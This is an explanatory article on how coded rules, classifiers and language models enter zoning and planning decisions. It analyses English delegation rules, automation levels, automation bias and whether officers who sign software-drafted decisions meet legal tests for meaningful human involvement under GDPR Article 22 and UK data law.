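# AI outputs and human overrides in zoning decisions

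## Who makes a zoning decision and where software enters

Zoning is the public control of how people use land. Usually, a local authority divides its territory into districts, sets out what owners may build and do in each, and rules on individual proposals. A zoning decision is a public authority's decision on what an owner may build on a site or how anyone may use it. The term covers planning permission in countries such as England, which have no American-style zoning map.

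Planning departments now use software to check drawings against rules, summarise objections and draft the reports that decision-makers rely on. How much this software can settle depends on who has the power to decide and how much discretion the law gives that person or body.

### Legislative, discretionary and rule-bound decisions

The broadest zoning decisions are legislative. In American cities, the elected council votes to adopt or amend the zoning map, usually after an appointed planning commission advises it. The council is making policy for whole districts and can choose among many lawful outcomes. English councils similarly adopt local plans, although an independent inspector examines the draft first.

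Most decisions concern a single site. Some, such as variances and special permits, are discretionary, meaning the authority weighs competing considerations and could lawfully reach more than one result. A variance lets an owner depart from a rule, for example by building closer to the boundary than the code allows because the lot is an awkward shape. A special permit, which many American codes call a conditional use permit, allows a use that the code accepts in a district only after case-by-case review, such as a nursery on a residential street. An appointed board, often called a board of adjustment or of zoning appeals, normally rules on variances after a public hearing. Depending on the place, special permits go to the same board, the planning commission or the council.

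In a rule-bound decision, the authority must approve any proposal that meets fixed, measurable standards, such as those for height and distance from the boundary. American lawyers call these decisions "ministerial", and a member of staff usually makes them without a hearing. California requires its cities to handle most applications for a second, smaller home on a house lot this way. Software is largely suited to these decisions, but not every standard is a simple measurement. Height on a sloping lot depends on where the code puts ground level, and if a code requires "compatible" materials, someone must judge whether they are.

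### How England weighs an application

Planning permission in England is almost entirely discretionary. Maldon District Council's *How is a planning application determined* sets out the legal test for residents, which comes from two Acts. Section 70(2) of the 1990 planning Act requires the authority to take into account the development plan, meaning the adopted planning policies for the area. Section 38(6) of a 2004 Act requires the authority to follow that plan unless "material considerations", which are other matters relevant to the use of land, indicate otherwise. These include national policy and a neighbour's loss of light.

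Suppose a plan says that rear extensions should project no more than four metres. A program can establish as well as a person can that a five-metre proposal breaks this policy. Under a rule-bound code, that measurement would decide the application. Where planners have discretion, they may still approve the proposal because the house next door already extends just as far, or refuse a compliant one because it would darken a neighbour's kitchen.

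Some parts of English planning are more rule-bound. National legislation grants permission outright for many small works, through what planners call permitted development rights. For some of these works, the owner must first ask the council whether it wants to approve certain details. Councils reported 5,200 such requests in January to March 2026, according to the housing ministry's *Planning applications in England* (2026). They found that 2,700 needed no approval, approved 1,500 and refused 1,000.

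Ministers want planning decisions to depend more on rules. On 17 August 2026 they published a new National Planning Policy Framework, which sets out national policy for England, with a covering letter titled *Creating a clear rules based planning system* (2026). The planning consultancy Bell Cornwell, in *The new National Planning Policy Framework is here*, describes the aim as replacing much of the earlier judgement-led decision-making with clearer national policies. But ministers had told Parliament in December 2025, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), that they would not give the national decision-making policies statutory force for now because of the risk and uncertainty involved. The framework therefore remains a material consideration, as the law firm Burges Salmon notes in *The August 2026 NPPF* (2026). Landmark Chambers' *Exploring the new NPPF* (2026), a barristers'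 presentation on the earlier draft, lists section 38(6) as unchanged. Firmer policies give a program more to check, but they do not oblige anyone to approve a scheme that passes every check.

### Officers, committees and the National Scheme of Delegation

The council, as local planning authority, normally has the power to grant or refuse permission. It acts through either a committee of elected councillors or an officer, a planner it employs to assess applications and who often decides them under delegated powers. *Planning applications in England* records that officers made 65,900 of the 68,400 decisions in January to March 2026, or 96%. Their share was around 75% in 2000. Householder applications, which are to alter or extend a single home, accounted for 49% of all decisions that quarter, and councils granted 91% of them.

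Each council used to draw up its own list of what officers could decide. In *National Scheme of Delegation* (UK Parliament, 2026), a written statement of 26 March, ministers argued that this variation created risk and uncertainty. The UK government's *Town and Country Planning (Discharge of Local Planning Authority Functions) (England) Regulations* (2026), in force since 31 October 2026, replaced the local lists with a national scheme that sorts applications by type into two schedules.

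Officers must decide everything in Schedule 1, which includes householder applications, minor commercial schemes, and housing schemes of one to nine homes on less than half a hectare. It also covers many technical consents, such as certificates that a use or building is lawful, and the later details of outline permissions, except permissions for 500 or more homes or 50,000 square metres or more of floorspace. The law firm Lester Aldridge explains in *National Scheme Of Delegation* (2026) that neither controversy nor a ward councillor's request is a ground for sending a Schedule 1 case to committee.

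Schedule 2 covers the larger planning applications, along with listed building consents, advertisements, work to protected trees and applications for development that has already happened. Officers decide these too, unless a nominated officer (usually the head of planning) and a nominated member (usually the committee chair) agree to refer the case to the committee. They must both think that it raises an issue of economic, social or environmental significance to the local area, or a significant planning matter. Councils do not have to apply this test to every Schedule 2 application, and a large number of objections is not enough to meet it.

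Applications in which the council, a councillor or an officer has an interest follow a separate route, where the same two people can agree to a referral without applying the significance test. The ministry told a House of Lords committee that the council chooses the route for any application on neither list (UK Parliament, *Sixth Report*, 2026).

The Local Government Association (LGA), which speaks for councils, supported the aim of a faster system but objected to much of this. In *Planning committee reform*, its response to the draft, the LGA asked for an exceptional route to committee for Schedule 1 cases with a significant local impact. It argued that the two-person test puts political pressure on the pair and bypasses democratic oversight whenever they disagree. It also argued that councillors should keep some form of "call-in", the power to send a case to committee. Ministers received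 611 consultation responses, many of which opposed a national scheme on principle. In their reply, also titled *Planning committee reform* (2026), ministers postponed the start by a month and promised a review by 31 October 2028, but did not restore call-in. The LGA wants that review in 2027, according to WiredGov's *Review planning decision rules a year earlier to assess democratic impact* (2026).

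Some councils went further than the LGA. Womble Bond Dickinson's *Are You Ready For The National Scheme Of Delegation* (2026) reports that members at Tameside, Central Bedfordshire, Bolton and Fenland voted against changing their constitutions to fit the scheme, and that Fenland's vote was unanimous. The Regulations still bind these councils.

The main argument for the reform is predictability. A law firm writing on Mondaq (2026) blames committee politics for delay and cites a report that a third of refused applications succeed on appeal. That figure is weak evidence against committees because it does not separate their refusals from those of officers, who make nearly all the decisions. The firm also worries that the referral criteria are so broad that councils will have "almost complete freedom" to send major commercial schemes to committee, which is close to the opposite of the LGA's fear.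 It is too early to tell which of them is right, and the answer will depend on how chief planners and committee chairs behave.

The change affects few cases. Committees made only about 2,500 of the 68,400 decisions in that quarter, though these presumably include many of the largest and most contested schemes. For software, the effect on routine cases matters more. An officer now decides every ordinary householder application, so no public committee debate can check a tool's influence on that officer before the decision notice is issued. The Regulations also forbid a council to make arrangements that limit the officer's discretion over the outcome. Read literally, this would stop a council from delegating applications on condition that officers follow a tool's recommendation. It adds to older legal limits on how far an authority may pass a decision to someone else.

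### One application, from submission to decision notice

A zoning decision can involve three kinds of software. Coded rules are conditions written by a person, such as "flag any extension deeper than four metres". The same input always gives the same output, and a mistake can usually be traced to a wrong rule or wrong data. A machine-learned classifier learns from labelled past examples to sort new items into categories, usually with a score. It can tell a site plan from a floor plan, but it can also repeat any bias in those examples. A large language model learns from vast amounts of text to produce plausible continuations. This allows it to summarise letters and draft prose, but also to write fluent sentences that the documents do not support.

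Vendors can combine language models with coded rules. For example, a language model may read a depth off a drawing, and a coded rule may then compare that depth with the limit. If the model misreads the depth, the result will still look exact.

*Use case library for AI in planning for councils* (2025) is the most detailed public list of points where software could enter the planning process. The Municipal Association of Victoria, in Australia, wrote it to guide software vendors. It draws possible uses from research and consultation with councils, planners and technologists, so it is not evidence that any tool works. Victoria has zones and planning schemes where England has local plans, but the order of work is similar enough that the list also applies to an English householder application, such as one for a rear extension.

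The applicant uploads a form, drawings and a fee, and the council checks that nothing is missing. Coded rules can confirm that each required document is there, and a classifier can spot one under the wrong title. The check has consequences even though nobody has yet looked at the merits, because the council's eight weeks for deciding a smaller application start only when the application is valid. (Major applications have 13 weeks.)

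Next, the council sorts the application by type and assigns it to a planner. MAV suggests that software could do this and a person could override it in unusual cases. In England, the type now also determines who may decide the application. If a sorting error leads a committee to grant a permission that an officer should have decided, a court could quash it.

The planner or a mapping system then runs a constraint search, checking whether the site is in a conservation area or flood zone and whether it has protected trees. The search mostly applies coded rules to map data. It is useful because it catches less common controls that busy planners miss, but it is unreliable when the map is out of date.

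The council then notifies neighbours and consults specialists. Victorian councils reported spending up to a full day on every five objections. A language model can group objections by theme and summarise them. MAV advises keeping the original letters beside the summary and having a person compare the two. It rules out letting software decide whether an objection is valid.

The planner then assesses the proposal. Software can measure the extension against the numerical parts of the policy and model its shadow on the house next door. MAV welcomes tools that produce a first assessment against the planning scheme and more consistent interpretations of it, but it lists complex policy interpretation as an inappropriate use because software cannot fix disagreements about what a policy means. A first assessment of anything beyond a measurement involves some interpretation, so a council that buys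 such a tool will have to decide for itself which interpretations are too complex for the software.

The assessment goes into the officer report, which recommends a decision and is the basis on which the authority decides the application. A language model can fill in the site history, propose standard conditions and draft the reasoning, while planners, in MAV's phrase, still "hold the pen". Some tools also produce a recommendation. One of them, PlanAssist, is in trials in England, and a planner must sign its output. An officer with delegated authority then grants or refuses permission. MAV rules out software for this step because planning decisions balance competing interests and somebody has to answer for them, and because planners who stop doing the core of the job may lose the skill.

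Officers are under time pressure at all these steps. Councils decided 93% of householder applications in January to March 2026 within eight weeks or a longer period agreed with the applicant, but the agreed extensions raise that figure. *Planning applications in England* reports that councils decided 56% of applications within the statutory eight weeks in the wider statistical class that includes householder applications. An officer with a queue of applications has good reason to welcome a finished draft, but also has less time to check it.

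The decision notice comes last, with any conditions attached. Software can copy the conditions from the report, which avoids manual copying errors. MAV wants a person to review the notice before it is sent. Authorities elsewhere have dropped that review for some rule-bound permits and let the software issue them.

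## The difference between deciding, recommending and screening

When software issues a permit by itself, its output decides the matter. More often an officer signs the notice, and the signature does not show how much the output determined the decision. The officer may have measured the drawings again and reached the same answer, or may have signed a finished draft without opening them. Official terms do not help much, because they can cover both automation and assistance. Designing Buildings' *Automated decision-making* quotes a UK government framework that uses "automated decision-making" both for decisions made without human judgement and for decisions in which software assists a person. In the narrower sense, an automated decision takes effect without a person considering the case. In decision support, software informs or recommends, and a person decides.

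### Formal authority and causal influence

Formal authority belongs to the person or body named on the decision notice. The software's output had causal influence on the decision if changing only that output, with the application, the rules and the rest of the file unchanged, would have changed the answer the applicant received. The output determined the decision if the result would have followed it whatever it was, so that nothing else in the file could have led the officer to a different result.

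Suppose a tool recommends refusing permission for a garage. If the officer would have refused it anyway, because it would block drivers' view of a junction, the recommendation had no influence. If she found the case finely balanced and the recommendation persuaded her to refuse, it influenced the result, but so did the drawings and the neighbours' letters. If she would have signed any recommendation, her approval was a rubber stamp and the recommendation determined the result. In all three cases, the officer has the formal authority and the software has none.

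When a tool recommends refusing a garage application and the officer refuses it, the signed file looks the same however much the recommendation influenced the officer. The tool produces only one recommendation for that application, so nobody can observe what the officer would have done with a different one. A council could estimate the influence by giving officers similar applications with different recommendations.

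*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions for the officer's oversight to be effective, which it treats as jointly necessary and sufficient. She must be able to change the outcome (causal power) and understand enough about the situation (epistemic access). She must also control her own actions and have intentions that fit the role, including a willingness to make the effort. The paper concedes that words such as "sufficient" leave the standard vague and that the standard varies with context. The conditions are therefore more useful for diagnosing why a review failed than for certifying that one succeeded.

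A name on the notice gives the public someone to hold responsible, but that person may not feel responsible. In an experiment on human oversight that involved a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than participants who had one. The setting was very different from a planning office, and the experiment measured what people felt, not how well they decided. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a compulsory signature will make an officer feel that the decision is hers.

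### Levels of automation

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have more precise terms for the stages between advice and action. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for choosing which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It divides the work into four functions, which PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, defines. Information acquisition is sensing and registering data, which in planning means reading drawings, collecting objections and retrieving map layers. Information analysis draws inferences from the data, as when a tool calculates site coverage or summarises letters. Decision selection is the choice between alternatives, such as approval and refusal. Action implementation carries out that choice by issuing the notice.

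*Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) reproduces a scale of ten levels of automation for selecting decisions and actions. The planning equivalents in the right-hand column are illustrations.

| Level | What the computer does | Planning equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help with the choice | The officer works out the decision alone |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | The screen lists approval, approval with conditions, refusal and a request for new plans |
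| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The list now contains only refusal and a request for new plans |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The tool recommends refusal |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The officer's signature releases the refusal notice |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | The notice goes out on Friday unless the officer objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The notice goes out and the officer receives a copy |
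| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The officer must look the case up |
| 9 | Acts, and itself selects what to report | The officer hears only about cases that the tool classes as unusual |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person | No officer can see or stop the case |

The largest change for an applicant comes between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, nothing happens until a person acts, which is what "human in the loop" means. From level 6 upwards, the output takes effect even if nobody acts. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the officer learns afterwards, which affects the chance of correcting a mistake but not who made the decision.

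The scale has an important gap for planning. It grades how the system selects and carries out a decision, so a tool that gathers and analyses all the evidence but suggests nothing sits at level 1, even though it can still determine the outcome.

### One proposal under five arrangements

Suppose a zoning code limits buildings to 40% of a lot but lets an officer allow a small excess that does no harm. On a 500-square-metre lot, buildings may cover 200 square metres. The software calculates that the owner's proposal would cover 210 square metres, or 42%. But it has wrongly included 12 square metres of open porch, which the code does not count, so the true figure is 198 and the proposal complies. An officer could override a refusal because she notices the measurement error, or she could miss the error and override the refusal because she thinks ten extra square metres are harmless.

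In the first arrangement, the software only reports the figure of 210, and the officer decides. She has no recommendation to override, since she can accept the figure and still approve the building if she judges the excess harmless. To depart from the figure itself, she has to go back to the drawing, notice the porch and measure again. This matters most if the code gives her no discretion. Anything over 200 then fails, and an officer who takes the figure on trust must refuse, so the output determines the decision even though the software made no recommendation.

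At level 4, the software recommends refusal. The officer still decides, and she must write up the decision either way. To override the software, she rejects the recommendation and gives reasons for approval. But "refuse" now combines a measurement with a judgement about whether the excess matters, and an officer may check the judgement carefully without checking the measurement.

In the third arrangement, the software drafts the refusal and the officer's signature releases it, as at level 5. Whether the software or the officer made the decision is open to argument. Gawron also describes an older five-part scale by Endsley and Kiris (1995), in which the system decides and acts in this mode while the human concurs. But the notice carries the officer's name. An officer who studied the drawings before signing may have made the decision, while one who signed without reading may only have concurred.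 Agreeing takes only a signature, but to override the software, she must withhold her signature, discard the draft and write an approval report. If she neither signs nor overrides, no refusal goes out.

At level 6, the software refuses the application unless an officer objects within, say, five working days, so that last protection disappears. An officer who opens the case, thinks about it and lets the time run out has decided to refuse. If she is on leave that week, nobody has considered the application and the refusal is an automated decision. The procedure is the same in both cases, so a council cannot say in general who decides. An officer can override the refusal only if she knows the case is waiting, finds the fault before the deadline and has permission to stop the notice.

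In the final case, the software refuses the application immediately, which puts it at level 7 or above. People decided how to treat proposals of this kind when they chose the 40% limit, wrote the check and switched on automatic refusal, but nobody considered or decided this porch application. Nobody can override the refusal before it takes effect. Afterwards, the council would have to withdraw or replace it, if the law allows, or the owner would have to appeal or apply again.

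*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes an overseer's capability from the feasibility of intervening, and the two change at different rates across these arrangements. Capability includes the overseer's authority, skill, willingness and grasp of the situation. Feasibility depends on factors such as effort, cost, delay and the organisation's own policies. The officer in the example may be just as skilled under the fourth arrangement as under the first, but intervening is harder because she now has a deadline to meet and a default to overcome.

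The level alone, though, does not show how much influence the system has. A careful officer at level 5 finds the porch that a hurried officer at level 1 misses. There is some evidence that higher levels make people worse at the task. Gawron reports that Endsley and Kiris found the most correct responses under manual control and the fewest under full automation. But Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a colleague that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that predictions often differ from real-life observations. For a planning department, the level fairly describes the procedure the council bought, but not how officers work within it.

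### Screening outputs

A screening output settles whether, when or by which route the authority considers an application, without recommending a decision on it. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) examined how the European data protection rule on solely automated decisions applies to processes that combine manual and automated stages. They pointed out that it is often unclear which stage contains the decision, and that an early automated step can rule out some outcomes even though a person acts later. In her review of the paper for Jotwell, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt suggests that the most significant problem may be the rule's focus on the last step, because earlier steps shape the choices left to the person who takes it.

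The simplest example is an application returned as incomplete. Suppose the owner of the 500-square-metre lot uploads the site plan under the wrong title and the software reports it missing. She cannot get permission, even though no one has refused the proposal. Burnley Council takes no further action until the missing information arrives, according to its *Why is my application invalid*, which describes a check by an officer. East Cambridgeshire District Council's *Invalid applications* gives applicants 21 days, after which the council returns the application and keeps £53.30 of a householder's fee. Councils enter an application on the planning register only once it is valid, according to Planning Portal's *How applications are processed*, so a mistaken return may leave no entry there.

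The software determined only that the council would not yet consider what the owner may build, not what the answer would be. If no officer looked at the file, that was itself an automated decision. Its influence on the zoning decision depends on what the owner does next. She loses a day if she uploads the plan again the next morning, but if she gives up, the effect on her is much like that of a refusal, except that nobody has assessed the scheme.

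This kind of error is at least easy to detect, because the applicant sees the output and knows what she sent. She can also dispute it formally. West Devon Borough Council's *What happens if I disagree with your decision?* tells applicants in England who think a requested document is unnecessary to serve a notice under article 12 of a 2015 planning order. The council must then either validate the application or state that it still requires the information. Its response can take as long as the normal period for deciding an application, so resending a misnamed file is quicker.

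Triage labels can affect a decision without recommending one, and they are harder to contest because the applicant may never learn of them. MAV suggests that software could rate an application's technical complexity and estimate how long it will take, but warns of bias against certain types of application. Suppose the tool labels our proposal "simple" and the officer gives it ten minutes. She accepts the figure of 210 and refuses. If the tool had labelled it "complex", she would have spent an hour on the drawings and found the porch.

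The best-known dispute about such labels comes from immigration. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes how the UK Home Office sorted visa applicants into three risk levels between 2015 and 2020, partly by nationality, and scrutinised some more than others. The Home Office said in its defence that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", and stopped using it before a court could hear a legal challenge. Applicants of certain nationalities were more likely to be refused and waited longer. This does not prove that the labels caused refusals, since a tool that sorted applicants accurately would also produce different refusal rates. The case is relevant to planning because it shows how a label can change the scrutiny an application receives, which may change the result. It does not show how large that effect is on planning applications, where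 the label describes a building rather than a person.

The European Commission has taken a more relaxed view of triage that only assigns work. It argued that officials would redirect by hand any case outside their experience. Palmiotto replies by comparing this to a hospital, where the wrong colour code can put a patient who needs urgent care at serious risk. The Commission's argument is reasonable when a basement excavation is sent to a planner who handles shop signs, because she will notice the mistake. It is much weaker when the system labels an application as needing little scrutiny, because she is then less likely to notice an error. Binns and Veale also point out that human input may be adequate across all applications taken together but missing for a subset of them. A council could truthfully report that its officers review applications thoroughly on average, even if those marked "simple"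 receive hardly any review.

A Dutch court faced a similar problem in a case about SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that the court found that submitting a risk report had a significant effect on the person concerned but no legal effect, and that it did not rule on whether this was automated decision-making. It seems an output can significantly affect someone even when it is unsettled whether the output counts as a decision.

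### Why omissions are harder to override

In the example proposal, the officer has found the porch, corrected the figure to 198 square metres and is ready to approve. Forty neighbours have written in, and a language model has summarised their letters under parking, noise and loss of light. The summary leaves out one letter that fits none of these headings. The neighbour who wrote it says the drawing puts the 20-metre shared boundary one metre too far into her garden. If she is right, the lot measures 480 square metres, the limit is 192 and the building is too large.

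The officer approves it. She had the authority, she considered the case and she had already corrected one of the software's mistakes, so nobody could call her a rubber stamp. Yet the summary changed the result if, with the letter in front of her, she would have checked the boundary and refused. (For an omission, the fair comparison is with the output that the software should have produced.)

A constraint that the software never flags works in the same way. According to Open Systems Lab, the planning software PlanX automatically checks map data and tells applicants and officers which policies and constraints apply to a property. It can do this only for layers that the council has published through Planning Data, the government's data service for England. Planning Data warns developers that an empty result does not mean a site has no constraints, because coverage varies by area. Its *Planning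 considerations backlog* lists 302 local matters that may affect a decision, although this total overstates the danger because it includes matters such as an affordability index and mobile phone coverage. The entry for abandoned mines was marked "Backlog" when it was last updated, in January 2025. An officer who sees no warning about mines cannot tell from that alone whether the ground is sound or the data are missing.

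A stated conclusion is easier to override partly because the reviewer knows what to check. The officer can test the figure of 210 by measuring one drawing, but to find out whether a summary has left anything out, she has to read all forty letters, which is the work the summary was meant to save. She may also have no reason to start checking, since nothing on her screen shows that a letter is missing, whereas a recommendation to refuse may seem wrong to her because it conflicts with something she knows, such as a similar building next door.

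In terms of the four conditions for oversight, an omission leaves the officer's power to decide intact but removes her epistemic access, so neither more authority nor a better override button will help her. Automation bias, the usual name for over-reliance on such tools, covers both following automated advice despite contrary evidence and missing what the system fails to flag. Experiments have to measure these errors separately, because a reviewer who resists bad advice may still miss omissions.

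Some omissions are easy to notice. An officer who has worked in a village for twenty years will see at once if a tool fails to mention its conservation area. A stated conclusion, on the other hand, can be very hard to challenge if it comes as a score with no reasons. Software can also report some of what it would otherwise leave out. A summary could list all forty letters with a line on each, and a constraint search could mark every map layer as "applies", "clear" or "no data", which would give the officer something specific to question. This works only for letters the system has received and constraints its designers included. For anything else, the council still depends on an officer who knows the area or a neighbour who complains.

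## What the law counts as a decision made by a person

No single legal test settles whether a person made the decision when an officer signs a software-drafted refusal without opening it, so the signature can be enough under one body of law but not another. Data protection law gives individuals rights when a machine decides something important about them, so its tests depend on how much a person contributed. Under administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, the first questions are whom the statute empowered to decide and what it required that person to do beforehand.

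### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal effect on them or affects them to a similar degree. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. A planning authority has no contract with applicants, and their consent would mean little because they cannot apply anywhere else, so in practice the authority would need a law that authorises the automation.

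A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a person signs it. The EU's data protection authorities said in 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful, and a reviewer who approves every score without checking it does not meet that standard. The authorities also read the article as a prohibition, so in their view a council could break it even if no applicant complained.

The EU Court of Justice widened the meaning of "decision" in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that the score can itself be the automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because only the lender would owe the applicant an explanation, and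 it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Suppose a planning department buys recommendations from an outside company, and its officers refuse almost every application that the software marks for refusal. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the recommendation might be the decision, whoever signs the notice. Applying the ruling to planning raises two difficulties. First, SCHUFA's score predicted how a person would behave, whereas a planning tool usually assesses a building. Second, frequent agreement does not prove strong reliance, since a careful officer will often agree with an accurate tool, and the Court did not say what rate of agreement would be enough. The Court's phrase is close in meaning to causal influence, and a signed file is equally poor evidence of both.

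Regulators enforce Article 22. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes a penalty for fully automated decisions to suspend or remove drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and for telling drivers too little about them. According to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, Uber was able to have a person review these decisions, but the Dutch authority required a review that could change the outcome and found that Uber's did not meet this standard. Uber has appealed. Being refused permission for a porch is far less serious than losing a livelihood, but the same reasoning would cover an officer who has no practical way to reject a draft.

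An applicant may also be entitled to know how the software works. Rijo describes a 2025 judgment (C-203/22) in which the Court required organisations to explain the procedure and principles they had actually applied. An organisation that claims a trade secret must put the claim to the competent authority or a court rather than refuse to answer. This matters to councils because they often buy software from vendors who would prefer to keep their methods private.

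The GDPR may soon change. The Council of the EU announced in October that member states had agreed a position on amending it (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations will begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 remains unchanged until the two institutions agree a text.

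### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person).

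The consequences of failing the test are milder than in the EU. British organisations may generally make significant decisions automatically if they tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive information, such as health data. Ministers can also make regulations declaring whether particular kinds of case involve meaningful human involvement. They could settle whether an officer's signature on a drafted report is enough.

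For now, the most detailed reading of the test is the draft guidance in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO was the UK's data protection regulator until the Information Commission took over its functions on 30 September 2026, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The guidance gives five criteria. The reviewer should assess the decision while her assessment can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. She should also have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision.

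An officer who signs without reading fails at least two of these criteria, however senior she is, because she has neither assessed the decision nor considered the data. A council cannot rely on sampling either, because the ICO wants reviewers to apply the criteria every time. If officers examine one refusal in ten, the other nine have no meaningful human involvement. The review must also come before the decision applies to the person, so a chance to object before an automatic refusal goes out is not enough if the officer never looks at the case. Human involvement in designing the system also does not meet the requirement.

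The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which happens while the organisation is making the decision, from human intervention, which a person can request after an automated decision. A council that offers to have an officer review any automatic refusal is providing a safeguard, but the refusal is still an automated decision.

The standard concerns the officer's part in the decision and does not guarantee a correct result. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. A planning officer who reads a report on site coverage, considers the figures and refuses permission would probably meet the standard too, even if she did not notice that the software had wrongly counted an open porch.

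Calling a tool "decision support" does not establish that a person made the decision. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the ICO found many employers described their recruitment software this way, when in practice there was often no meaningful human involvement. Recruitment tools judge people, so the finding is weak evidence of how often councils make the same mistake. But it shows why a regulator would want to see how officers work as well as the procurement documents. The draft guidance tells organisations to keep a record of how a person was involved.

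The part of the guidance that is most awkward for planning concerns fixed rules. The ICO says that a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information in some way, and that applying a rule a human has already set is not enough. It gives the example of a business that chooses which payment cards to accept and has software reject the others. A program that refuses every building covering more than 40% of its lot looks much the same. On this reading, the council made the decision when it adopted the limit, and the applicant has none of the safeguards even though nobody considered her proposal. Yet the same guidance lists the refusal of a permit as a legal effect. Both statements can be true if the safeguards cover only permits that depend on an assessment of personal information, but that would exclude much of the automation most likely in zoning.

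Summaries probably fall outside the rules as well. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of generative AI summarising a meeting, which in most cases is unlikely to have a legal or similarly significant effect. A summary of forty objections seems similar, although leaving out one objection could change the outcome. If an officer reads the summary attentively and decides for herself, she will probably count in law as meaningfully involved, even if nobody checks what the software left out.

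None of this guidance is final. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation closed on 29 May 2026 and that the ICO had promised a final version that summer. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as "forthcoming" on 13 November. A separate statutory code, which courts will have to take into account where relevant, is not expected to take effect until 2027. The basic standard is unlikely to disappear in the meantime, because the regulator already required more than a "rubber stamp" under the old Article 22, according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*.

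### Whose data an application contains

These rules protect people, so they apply to a planning application only if it contains personal data and the decision concerns an identifiable individual. A householder application usually gives the owner's name, address and phone number. It may also contain health information, for example if the owner wants a ground-floor bedroom because she uses a wheelchair. If software took her disability into account in an automatic decision, the stricter rules on sensitive data would apply.

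The measurements of her house are less clearly personal data. The EU Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that information relates to a person if it is linked to her by its content, purpose or effect. Drawings of a named owner's home arguably meet that test when a council processes them to decide whether she may extend it. Deleting her name before the software runs would not necessarily change this, because the address can still identify her.

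The British safeguards also require the decision to be significant "in relation to" the individual and to depend at least partly on personal data. A council could argue that its software assessed only a building, and that planning permission in England normally attaches to the land and passes to the next owner. The homeowner could reply that the refusal stops her from building on her own property. Her argument seems stronger on the refusal's legal effect, but the council's is stronger on what the software evaluated.

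A company that applies has no rights under Article 22 or its British replacement, because both protect only living people. The form may name a director or an architect, and the council must handle those details lawfully, but refusing the company's warehouse is not normally a decision about either of them. A sole trader can have these rights, because the business and the person are legally the same. If a homeowner and a property company submit identical plans for neighbouring houses and software refuses both, the homeowner may be able to demand human intervention under data protection law, but the company cannot.

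A neighbour is in a weaker position than the homeowner. Her objection contains personal data, but the application concerns someone else's land. She would have to show that the decision also had a legal or similarly significant effect on her, perhaps because it would leave her kitchen in shadow. Administrative law grounds are more useful to companies and neighbours because they do not depend on whose data the software used.

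### Delegation and fettered discretion

Someone who holds a legal power generally cannot pass it to somebody else unless the law allows this. In England, section 101 of the Local Government Act 1972 lets a council arrange for a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another authority to carry out its functions. In the *Hillingdon* case of 1986, the High Court held that a council could not delegate enforcement decisions to the chair of its planning committee, because one councillor is not a committee. Section 101 does not list software either, and the 2026 Regulations on delegated planning decisions also give the decision to an officer.

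An officer may still rely on a mapping system, a drainage engineer's advice or a junior colleague's draft, provided that she makes the decision herself. It is harder to say when help becomes delegation. A vendor might argue that a program applying a fixed rule is merely the officer's instrument, like a calculator. That argument is reasonable for a 40% limit from which nobody may depart, but much weaker for a tool that weighs a neighbour's loss of light against the benefits of a larger home, because the software is then making the choice that the law gave to the officer.

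American law similarly distinguishes between staff and outsiders. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that agencies may normally delegate decisions to their own subordinates, but not to outside bodies unless Congress has allowed it. State law governs zoning, so the ruling does not bind a planning board, but it could support a legal challenge to a city that adopts a private vendor's conclusions without considering them.

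The rule against fettering discretion applies even if the right person signs the decision. An authority with discretion may follow a policy, but it must remain willing to consider a case for departing from it. In *British Oxygen* (1970), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, accepted that a ministry could adopt a firm rule for grants as long as it still listened to anyone with something new to say.

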